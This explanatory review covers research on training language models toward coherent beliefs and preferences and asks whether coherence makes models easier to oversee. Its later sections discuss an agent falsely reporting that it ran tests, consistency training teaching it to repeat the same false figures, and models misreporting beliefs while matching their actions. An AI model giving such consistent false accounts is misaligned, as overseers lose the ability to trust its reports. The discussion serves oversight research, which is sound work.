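Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on conversations in which the assistant gave the Bayesian program's recommendations. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. They then tested the models on flights and on two tasks not in the training data, recommending hotels and recommending real products from an online shop. The table shows the range of final accuracy across the three models.

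| Task | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Online shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

The Bayesian program's recommendations were often wrong, but they were better training data than the correct answers. This is probably because the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that the assistant could not yet know, so training on correct answers rewards lucky guesses. The program's recommendation always follows from the evidence in the conversation, so a model can learn the method that produced it.

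Qiu and colleagues also tested the models with 500 human users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. The models trained on Bayesian answers again did better than those trained on correct answers. They even did better than the Bayesian program, perhaps because the program assumes that users always follow their preferences.

A model could copy the program's recommendations without forming similar beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by examining the activations of the Gemma models. The model trained on Bayesian answers chose the same flight as the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. The researchers could estimate each model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its activations.

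They then changed those activations to represent a different preference, such as a liking for expensive flights, and checked whether the recommendations changed as the program's would. The model trained on Bayesian answers passed this test 77% of the time and the other model 52%, compared with 50% by chance. So the first model used its beliefs at least partly to choose flights, while the second showed little sign of doing so.

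Tsvilodub and colleagues also entered each model's estimated beliefs into the program's formula for choosing a flight. For the model trained on Bayesian answers, this raised agreement with the program only from 84% to 86%, which suggests that most of its remaining errors came from imperfect beliefs. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its estimated beliefs contained useful information about the user that its choices didn't reflect.

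The method's main limitation is that someone must first build the Bayesian program, which requires listing every possible set of preferences and specifying how preferences lead to choices. Qiu and colleagues could not do this for online shopping because there are too many possible preferences to list. The model's improvement on that task suggests that a developer might not need a program for every subject. But all three tasks involve inferring a user's tastes from their choices, so the experiments do not show whether the training would also stop a model from assigning a 60% probability to both a claim and its negation.

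## Training for consistent preferences and expected utility

Dutch-book penalties apply to beliefs. For preferences, Andrews proposes penalties based on what a model buys with a limited budget. These rely on revealed preference, the idea in economics that purchases show what a buyer prefers. If a shopper could afford either of two baskets of goods and chose the first, the shopper must like it at least as much as the second.

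Andrews has not trained a model with these penalties. Researchers have measured the coherence of models' preferences much more often than they have trained for it, and their results conflict.

### Choices from a budget

Suppose a model plays a shopper who spends $10 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week, a packet of coffee costs $1 and a packet of tea costs $2, and the model buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 coffees and 2 teas.

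Each basket cost $10 in the week the model bought it, but would have cost only $8 in the other week. In the first week, the model could have bought the second basket and $2 worth of extra coffee or tea, so it must prefer the first basket. By the same reasoning, its purchase in the second week means it must prefer the second basket, which contradicts the first preference.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. If one purchase or a chain of purchases reveals that a shopper likes basket A at least as much as basket B, the shopper must never buy B when A would have cost less.

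The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, for which more is always better, makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford. The theorem also gives a way to check this. For each purchase, look for a number u, the value of the basket, and a positive number λ, the value of an extra dollar, such that for every pair of purchases:

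u(other basket) − u(chosen basket) ≤ λ × (cost of other basket − cost of chosen basket)

Both costs are at the prices when the shopper made the choice. In the example, the two conditions are:

- u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁ × (8 − 10)
- u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂ × (8 − 10)

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no utility function can explain the two purchases.

GARP either holds or fails, but training needs a penalty that can fall gradually. Andrews uses Afriat's efficiency index, which ignores weaker comparisons. At a level e between 0 and 1, the purchased basket counts as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most e times the budget. The index is the highest level at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected basket would have cost 80% of the budget, so the contradiction remains at every level above 0.8. The index is therefore 0.8,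 and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

If the model had bought 4 coffees and 3 teas in the first week, and 3 coffees and 4 teas in the second, each basket would have cost $11 in the other week. Neither purchase would reveal a preference between the two baskets, so the penalty would be zero.

The index can miss a violation when a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. Suppose the budget is $9, and the model buys 1 coffee and 4 teas in the first week and 3 of each in the second. The second basket would have cost exactly $9 in the first week, while the first basket would have cost only $6 in the second week. These choices violate GARP, but lowering e slightly below 1 removes the first comparison, so the index is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, because exact ties then have probability zero.

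A developer could instead measure how much money a trader could extract from the model. In the first example, the trader could buy each basket for $8 in the week when it is cheaper and sell it to the model for $10 in the other week, making $4 in total. Such measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, but they can jump when the model changes its purchases only slightly, which makes them less suitable for training.

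A penalty may also have little to correct when the budget problems are easy. Andrews cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's efficiency index averaged above 0.997 on four kinds of budget task, higher than human subjects scored in similar experiments. Those tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, so Andrews suggests larger problems might expose more violations.

### Testing beliefs and preferences together

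A model can pass separate tests of its beliefs and preferences and still fail to combine them consistently. Suppose the model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry.

| | Rain ticket | Dry ticket | Budget | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60 cents | 40 cents | $8 | 10 rain, 5 dry |
| Second round | 40 cents | 60 cents | $16 | 10 rain, 20 dry |

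These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second set of tickets would have cost $14 in the first round, which the model could not afford. But no single belief about the weather could explain both purchases.

In the first round, the model will have $10 if it rains and $5 if it doesn't. Assume that an extra dollar is worth no more to the model when it has more money. Rain tickets cost one and a half times as much as dry-day tickets, so buying more of them makes sense only if rain is at least one and a half times as likely as a dry day. The model must therefore give rain a probability of at least 60%. In the second round, by the same argument, it must give a dry day a probability of at least 60%.

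The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a general test for such conflicts in 2015. It pairs larger payouts with smaller ones so that each kind of weather and each round appear equally often among the larger payouts and the smaller ones. The unknown beliefs and the value of money in each round then cancel out, leaving a condition on prices. If you divide the price of the larger payout by the price of the smaller one in each pair, and multiply the results, the product must not exceed 1. Here it is (60/40) × (60/40) = 2.25, which fails the test. Echenique and Saito proved that purchases pass every such comparison if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function explain them all.

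Andrews turns this into a penalty by multiplying the larger payout in each pair by a factor E and dropping the pair if the result no longer exceeds the smaller payout. The penalty is 1 − E, where E is the highest value up to 1 at which no conflict remains. In the example, each larger payout is twice the smaller one, so E and the penalty are both 0.5. Unlike the efficiency index, this penalty is zero only when the purchases pass the test.

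The penalty, however, measures how lopsided the purchases are, not how far apart the implied beliefs are. If the model had bought 10 rain and 9 dry tickets in the first round, and 18 rain and 20 dry tickets in the second, the penalty would be only 0.1, even though the purchases would still imply a probability of at least 60% for both rain and a dry day.

The test also assumes that people treat unknown odds like known ones. Tak and colleagues offered models a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. Most of the models nearly always chose the known urn. This choice could be consistent if a model believes the unknown urn contains few red balls. But if the model also avoided the unknown urn when black balls won the prize, no single probability could explain both choices. Andrews notes that some people would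 want an AI system to be cautious about unknown odds, and points to tests based on weaker axioms that allow such caution.

Andrews found no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's test, or a similar one, to a language model's choices.

### How coherent models' preferences are

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 510 on subjects such as personal finances and global politics. They found that a utility function could represent the models' preferences, and that larger models had more coherent preferences. Some of the models' values were unappealing.

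Later studies asked models different questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes a test in which twelve models chose between investments with stated returns and risks. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set slightly better or worse. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked which of two moral violations was worse. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked how much a customer with certain preferences would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

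| Subject of the choices | What counts as coherent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | Choices among three investments do not form a cycle | 86% to 100% of triples, depending on the model |
| Improved outcomes | Improving an outcome never makes the model choose it less often | 10% to 80% of cases, depending on the model |
| Moral violations | All 21 choices in a set fit one ranking | 36 of 60 sets |
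| Prices | One dollar value for each item fits all the answers | No model passed all nine tests |

All these studies used hypothetical questions, and a model's answers may not match its actions. The results also differ because some tests are much stricter than others.

### Small changes to an option

Suppose a model prefers an excellent generator to a reliable one, and a reliable one to a week's holiday. It should then also prefer the excellent generator to the holiday. If it chooses the holiday instead, its preferences form a cycle.

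Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 outcomes, each in seven versions from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times and swapping the order of the options half the time. A model passed a case if the share of answers favouring the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of cases on average.

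When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. They were inconsistent only when they compared the versions with something else.

The pass mark was strict, since a fall from 10 favourable answers to 9 anywhere along the seven versions was enough to fail. The models did better on a looser measure, in which Ajayi and colleagues used the quality of each version to predict choices they had held back. The predictions ranked these choices correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the versions were shuffled. Most models therefore responded to improvements in the right direction, but with frequent reversals.

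A model can also pass the strict test by ignoring the improvements or always picking the first option, because it then never chooses an improved outcome less often. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices changed little between versions, and it had the smallest share of cases with a statistically clear trend, 58%. Such steady choices may be reasonable if every version of an outcome is better than the alternative, or every version is worse, but the pass rate alone cannot distinguish firm preferences from insensitivity to the improvements.

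Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale. With reasoning off, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. Three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across many models. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect of size is hard to isolate because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones.

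### The order of the options, and what averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues used seven moral principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Each of their six sets of questions contained one violation of every principle, which made 21 pairs. The sets ranged from severe violations to mild ones. They gave every set to five models in two orders.

In 36 of the 60 resulting sets of answers, the more probable answer to every question fitted a single ranking of the violations. Answering 21 such questions by tossing a coin would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But only 8 sets fitted a ranking when every answer had to have a probability of at least 90%.

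The rankings also depended heavily on which violation came first in the question. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast judged physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. Some of the consistent rankings may even result from the order of the options. If the questions follow a fixed list, a model that always picks the first option will reproduce the order of the list, and will reverse its ranking when the options are swapped.

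When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of these models, the ranking did not match any that the model had produced in a single set. Averaging can create an order out of cycles, as in this made-up example:

| Probability that the model judges | First set | Second set | Average |
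|---|---|---|---|
| A worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second set has the opposite cycle. But A has the worst average, followed by B and then C.

This helps explain why the investment study found so few cycles. The researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options before checking for cycles. That is a sensible way to separate a model's preferences from its position bias, but a user sees only one order. They also scored each group of three investments separately, whereas a single cycle anywhere rules out a consistent ranking of seven moral violations. Seven items contain 35 groups of three. If each group independently had a 98% chance of having no cycle, all 35 would be free of cycles only about half the time.

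The investment study did find position bias when it tested for it directly. Given two identical investments, nine of the twelve models put, on average, over 95% of their probability on one of the two labels. The bias is harmless in that case, but it can decide the choice between options that are nearly equal in value.

The researchers also added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. This should not affect the choice between the first two, under a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (which is different from the independence axiom of expected utility). The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, where 1 means that the odds between the first two options stayed the same and 0.12 means that they changed roughly fifteenfold. But these changes seldom reversed a choice unless the two options were close.

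### Asking for amounts

Preferences can be consistent in order but inconsistent in strength. Ford and colleagues tested this by asking for dollar amounts in two ways. They asked for the most a customer would pay for an item, and they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay up to $400 for flight A, which costs $350, and up to $300 for flight B, which costs $280. Flight A is then worth $50 more than its price to the customer, and flight B is worth $20 more. The offers should be equally attractive if B's price falls by $30. If the model estimates that it must fall by $60, that differs from the price cut implied by its first estimates by $30, or about 10% of the flights' average price.

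Ford and colleagues put such questions to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked each question 15 times to separate lasting conflicts from random variation, then found the dollar values that best fitted all the answers. With these values, the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotel rooms.

Five models failed all nine tests. Qwen 3.6 27B failed only four, although its errors on hotel rooms were the largest. It probably failed fewer because its answers varied more between repetitions, which makes a lasting conflict harder to detect.

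The conflicts changed the amounts more often than they changed which offer the model favoured. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly pointed to different offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons. A shopping assistant could therefore recommend a different flight only because its developer chose the other kind of question. Ford and colleagues did not test people, who are also inconsistent about what they would pay, so the results do not show whether models are less consistent than the customers they represent.

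### Reasoning before answering

Wasson and colleagues and the investment study looked at the probabilities for a model's first word, so their results apply only to answers without written reasoning. Tak and colleagues, who found that reasoning increases compliance with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, tested each axiom as follows:

- **Completeness:** The model answers each question twice, with the options swapped. It passes if it makes the same choice both times, and fails if it declines to compare the options.
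- **Transitivity:** The model compares three options in pairs. In one case, the options are telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that causes a death.
- **Continuity:** The model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100%, it should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
- **Independence:** The model compares two options, such as $30 and $20. It then compares a 67% chance of each, with $10 otherwise, and should make the same choice.

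The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise the model's monetary gain, so they test whether the model can calculate and follow an instruction more than whether it has coherent preferences of its own. Reasoning should help with both tasks.

The names of the axioms can also mislead. In the investment study, completeness means only that the model answers with one of the labels offered. A model that always answers "A" would score perfectly on that test but fail the one Tak and colleagues used.

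Ajayi and colleagues gave the models no such goal, but reasoning still helped in most cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which improving an outcome never made the model choose it less often.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
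| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The gains were large only for the GPT-5.4 models, and GLM-4.5 became less consistent. Letting some models reason may be enough to make their preferences more coherent, but developers can't rely on this for every model.

### What researchers have trained

Some of the closest work does not train a language model's own preferences. Andrews reports that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned a time-series model, which predicts how quantities change over time, on artificial data that satisfied GARP. The model learned to expect consistency from consumers, and its predictions of their choices improved substantially. Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps against language models, then corrected the models' answers after the models gave them.

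The investment study includes an experiment that did train a language model's choices. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a utility function for investments:

value = return − β × (return² + risk²)

Return means expected return and risk means standard deviation, both in percent. A higher β makes the model more cautious. The researchers trained one version with β = 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another with β = 0.0045. Suppose one investment has a return of 12% and a risk of 50%, and another has 5% and 10%. With the lower β, their values are 11.7 and 5.0, so the model should choose the first. With the higher β, the values are 0.1 and 4.4, so it should choose the second.

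The main part of the loss compares the model's log odds of choosing A over B with their target:

loss = average of (log odds − κ × (value of A − value of B))²

The constant κ sets how decisive the model should be. Further terms penalised violations of particular axioms. To discourage cycles, for example, one term required the strengths of the preferences for A over B and for B over C to add up to the strength of the preference for A over C. Others required identical investments to have equal odds, and the odds to stay the same when a clearly worse investment was added.

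On new investments, both versions closely followed their intended attitudes to risk, with estimated values of β of 0.000087 and 0.00456. The effects on coherence were mixed (1 is a perfect score):

| Test | Original model | Trained, β = 0.0001 | Trained, β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats identical options equally | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Avoids cycles | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Ignores a clearly worse third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

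The more cautious version was worse than the original on the last two tests, although the loss included terms for both. Part of the reason may be that the original model had very weak preferences, so its odds had little room to change. An earlier cautious version, trained without most of the extra terms, had almost no cycles but scored 0.587 on ignoring a worse option, so the terms probably helped on that test. Training for several axioms at once can evidently improve one while making another slightly worse.

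A model that matched the utility function perfectly would satisfy all the expected-utility axioms within this task, because the function is a form of expected utility. But the researchers chose that function in advance, whereas Andrews wants to impose the axioms and leave the utility function unspecified. The experiment also covered only one-word choices between investments, and the loss had no term for the independence axiom.

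None of these experiments trained a language model agent on the full expected-utility axioms, and Andrews's August 2026 review of related work mentions none that did. It is therefore unknown whether such training would work, or whether it would carry over from shopping problems to an agent's decisions in long tasks.

A model can avoid Andrews's preference penalties without doing its task well, as it can with the Dutch-book penalty, so a developer would still need a task loss. A model that always spends half its budget on coffee and half on tea satisfies GARP at any prices, whatever the customer likes to drink. A model that always buys equal numbers of rain and dry tickets passes Echenique and Saito's test without using any information about the weather.

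## Whether a coherent agent is easier to oversee

If training did make a model's beliefs and preferences coherent, an overseer could generalise from one answer to reworded and logically related questions, and could catch errors without knowing the correct answers. The overseer could also summarise many of the model's choices in one utility function and use it to predict new ones.

So far, the evidence is strongest for predicting simple decisions from a stated probability, and much weaker for predicting general behaviour from a utility function. Checks for contradictions catch errors, but become less useful once a developer trains on them.

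### Catching errors without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) examines how people could find mistakes in a system that outperforms them. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since no team can win the tournament otherwise. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check does not show which.

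They tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions should get the same score. For example, if a player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after that move.

| Change that should not affect the score | Score differs by more than 0.05 | Score differs by more than 0.5 |
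|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions in the chess engine Leela's evaluations were rare but sometimes serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black played it, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. An algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

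Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in language models. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse in later years, which is impossible. GPT-3.5 sometimes denied a suspect bail but granted it after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's history.

These checks miss any error that leaves the answers in agreement. If Leela overrated a position and its mirror image equally, comparing the two evaluations would not reveal the error.

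Similar checks can apply to tasks that have no single right answer. Suppose a novelist asks a model to describe her style, and later asks it to write a scene from that description. If the two tasks invert each other, the scene will resemble her writing. Transitivity would mean that translating a contract from Polish into English and then into Korean gives about the same result as translating it directly into Korean. If the wording of a request made no difference, users could concentrate on what to ask for. Users could better predict the output of a model that met all these requirements.

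If the new scene is unlike the novelist's writing, the check fails, but the fault could again lie in either the description or the scene. The description could also pass the check by being a private code, full of cues that the model can use but a person would misread. Requiring every paraphrase of the description to work equally well would make such a code harder to maintain.

### From a stated probability to a decision

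The best evidence that an overseer can generalise from one answer to others comes from Smolin and Wilder, who predicted models' answers from a single inferred degree of belief. In a harder test, they predicted answers to kinds of question that they had not used to fit their statistical model. They described the same decision in three ways:

- act if the probability of the event is at least 33%
- act on the basis that missing the event costs twice as much as a false alarm
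- accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't

Someone who wants the best average result should act at the same probability in all three cases. Smolin and Wilder fitted their statistical model to two of the descriptions and predicted decisions under the third. They also fitted it to two subject areas, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and predicted decisions in another. For the most capable AI models, the predictions almost perfectly separated the cases where the AI acted from those where it didn't.

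Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. These models often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Their decisions still tended to follow their inferred beliefs, but an overseer would need to study each type of question separately.

Predictions also generally improved when the evidence came from the same line of reasoning as the decision. An overseer may therefore learn less about what a running copy of a model will do by questioning a fresh copy than by questioning the running one. The experiments covered only single decisions about yes-or-no unknowns, so they don't show whether the same method would predict an agent's actions over a long task.

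*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) provides further evidence that stated probabilities are informative. Models estimated their chances of success at tasks and decided whether to accept contracts to do them. Their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates, even when the estimates were inaccurate. For example, a model that accepts a contract when it estimates a 60% chance of success should also accept at 70%.

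#### Information missing from the stated probability

A model's decisions can also depend on information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses the disease in 20 of these patients. Of those 20, 12 have it (60%), compared with 18 of the other 80 (22.5%). The diagnoses partly distinguish the sick from the healthy, even though the stated probabilities are all the same. Someone who saw only the probabilities could not have predicted which patients the model would diagnose.

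*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of gap in four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Models stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The models were GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

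In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not. Knowing the decision reduced the squared error of predictions of the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama. The reduction was largest for heart disease, where even DeepSeek's decisions reduced the error by 22%. Correcting the calibration of the stated probabilities did not eliminate the decisions' extra information.

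They also tested whether a higher stated probability made a model more likely to choose actions suited to a sick patient. The decisions clearly followed this pattern in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in one, Llama on fever. The other six results were compatible with the pattern but did not establish it.

Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on the expected evidence check, which requires the overall probability to equal a weighted average of the probabilities given each possible finding. This may be the most important result for training, because it means a Dutch-book penalty might make a model's probabilities consistent with each other without making them a better guide to its decisions. If an overseer mainly wants to predict decisions, the training should include decisions too.

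Passing all these tests would not prove that a model had reported its beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and choose actions to match.

### From choices to a utility function

A utility function could summarize a model even more compactly than a list of beliefs, since one set of numbers would account for the model's choices across many subjects. But many utility functions fit any finite set of choices, and they can imply different choices in new situations.

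Suppose a model prefers that a hospital receive a donation today rather than next month, and next month rather than never. Both of these utility functions fit:

| | Today | Next month | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second function | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Now consider a model that must choose between a certain donation next month and a gamble with equal chances of a donation today and no donation at all. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions. A model with the first function would therefore choose the certain donation, and a model with the second would choose the gamble.

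Asking about this gamble would rule out one of the two functions, but infinitely many others would remain. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an overseer who knew a coherent model's preferences over every possible gamble could determine its utilities, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. A finite set of questions leaves a range of possible values for each outcome, and may reveal nothing about outcomes that weren't in any question.

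The problem is worse if the utility function can depend on every detail of a situation. Yamin and colleagues note that such a function could fit any behaviour, by assigning 1 to whatever the model does in each case and 0 to everything else. A function built this way would match every past action but would not help the overseer predict new ones. A useful summary has to be simpler than the behaviour it describes, and the overseer has to test it on new behaviour.

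#### Whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to a model's choices predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method of measuring preferences and had seven models choose between pairs of similar outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of people from two different countries. Other pairs concerned animal species, followers of different religions, or political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

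The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in another it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing which outcome went with which entry.

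If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, their entries for those outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

The judges could detect differences in quality when Zhou and Ackerman changed other parts of the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
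|---|---|
| A preferred outcome in place of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for extra effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" in place of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome in place of none | 40.5% |

The models could therefore produce better work, and the harmful outcomes made it worse. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives gave no better results than a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference.

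Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a model's choices between outcomes do not predict how well it writes. A model that has learned to do good work for every user would show no effect in this experiment, but its preferences could still matter when it makes a decision. This explanation fits an experiment they cite by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models did tasks.

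A model's stated preferences can also fail to predict its decisions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questions about their preferences with their choices in games. The researchers fitted preferences to the answers, then used them to predict the outcome of each game's final round. They chose the final round because no later moves remained, so differences in planning could not explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself. For the other player's money and for effects on the environment, the size of the mismatch varied by game and model.

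None of these experiments trained models to have coherent preferences. Such training might make a model's actions match its stated preferences more closely if it included both. If it included only choices between described outcomes, a utility function could predict those choices more accurately, but the rest of the model's behaviour could remain as hard to predict as before.

### How training weakens a check

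An overseer can use consistency checks to find errors, because wrong answers often fail them. Training a model to pass these checks can make them less useful, because the model can learn to make its answers agree without making them true.

Suppose an overseer asks a model 100 pairs of related questions and checks whether the two answers in each pair are consistent. The model answers both questions correctly in 50 pairs, which all pass the check because true answers cannot contradict each other. Of the 50 pairs with at least one mistake, 30 fail and 20 pass. So 50 of the 70 pairs that pass, or 71%, are fully correct.

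The developer then trains the model on the check until 95% of faulty pairs pass. Suppose the training also makes the model more accurate, so that it now answers 60 pairs correctly. Of the 40 faulty pairs, 38 pass, making 98 passes in total, of which only 61% are fully correct. Although the model is more accurate, a pass is now weaker evidence that its answers are right, and the check exposes only two faulty pairs.

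In experiments, ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts more coherent but did not reliably make them more accurate, and some of Dragonevskiy's models learned to give confident answers that rarely contradicted each other but had little to do with the truth. Pres and colleagues warn that a model could also avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that it commits to very little.

An overseer could leave some checks out of training, but the model may learn to pass those too. When Dragonevskiy trained a model on one phrase for negation, most of the improvement carried over to a different phrase. This is good if the aim is coherence, but it also means the second phrase would have been a poor independent test of whether the model's answers were true.

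#### Consistent lies

Cross-questioning could become less effective for the same reason. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect lies, on the assumption that consistency is easier for a model when it is telling the truth. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that it has tested a program. An overseer could ask how many tests it ran, how long they took and which ones failed. Without consistency training, the agent might claim to have run 400 tests in one answer and 250 in another. Consistency training could teach it to give the same false number each time.

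Pres and colleagues expect consistency training to make deception harder to sustain if the training covers a wide enough range of situations. They also argue that a model trained to explain its behaviour faithfully might report an intention to deceive. But they accept that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty. Neither they nor Fluri and colleagues tested how consistency training affects lie detection.

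If the training only checks whether the agent's answers are consistent with each other, an invented story can pass. If it also checks them against the computer's record of which tests ran, the false report will fail even if the agent's answers are consistent.

### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

A developer who wants to know what a model will do can train it to answer that question directly. In Pres and colleagues' framework, the developer can adjust the model's description of its behaviour to fit what it does, which makes its reports more accurate. The developer can instead adjust the behaviour to fit the description, which can make the model behave better if it has described good behaviour.

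Models often need this training. Pres and colleagues cite Han and colleagues (2025) and Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who found that models often describe themselves as well behaved but do not reliably act that way.

The same approach can test the reasons a model gives for a decision. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low. The developer raises only the income and asks again. If the model still rejects the application, its explanation was incomplete or false. Training can then reward explanations that correctly predict the model's decisions after such changes. In related work, Turpin and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning helped models mention biases they had acquired during reinforcement learning.

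Descriptions can also cover a model's internal processes. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A researcher can replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes to "Italy". Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain their own computations, using this kind of intervention to check the explanations.

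To check a model's stated uncertainty, the developer asks it how likely it is to answer a question correctly, then has it answer many times and checks how often it is right. Damani and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison to train models to report their uncertainty more accurately. This training requires knowing the correct answers, unlike most consistency training.

Pres and colleagues also propose asking a model to write prompts that would make it break a given rule. The developer would run each prompt and reward the model for correctly predicting the failure. This could uncover faults an overseer would not think to look for, and the developer could then train the model to resist those prompts.

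Accurate self-description has an important advantage over agreement between factual answers because an overseer can check it against the model's behavior. The overseer may be unable to check a forecast for 2040, but can check whether a model refuses a request by making the request. Even after training, the overseer can write new requests, ask the model to predict how it will respond, and compare the predictions with what it does.

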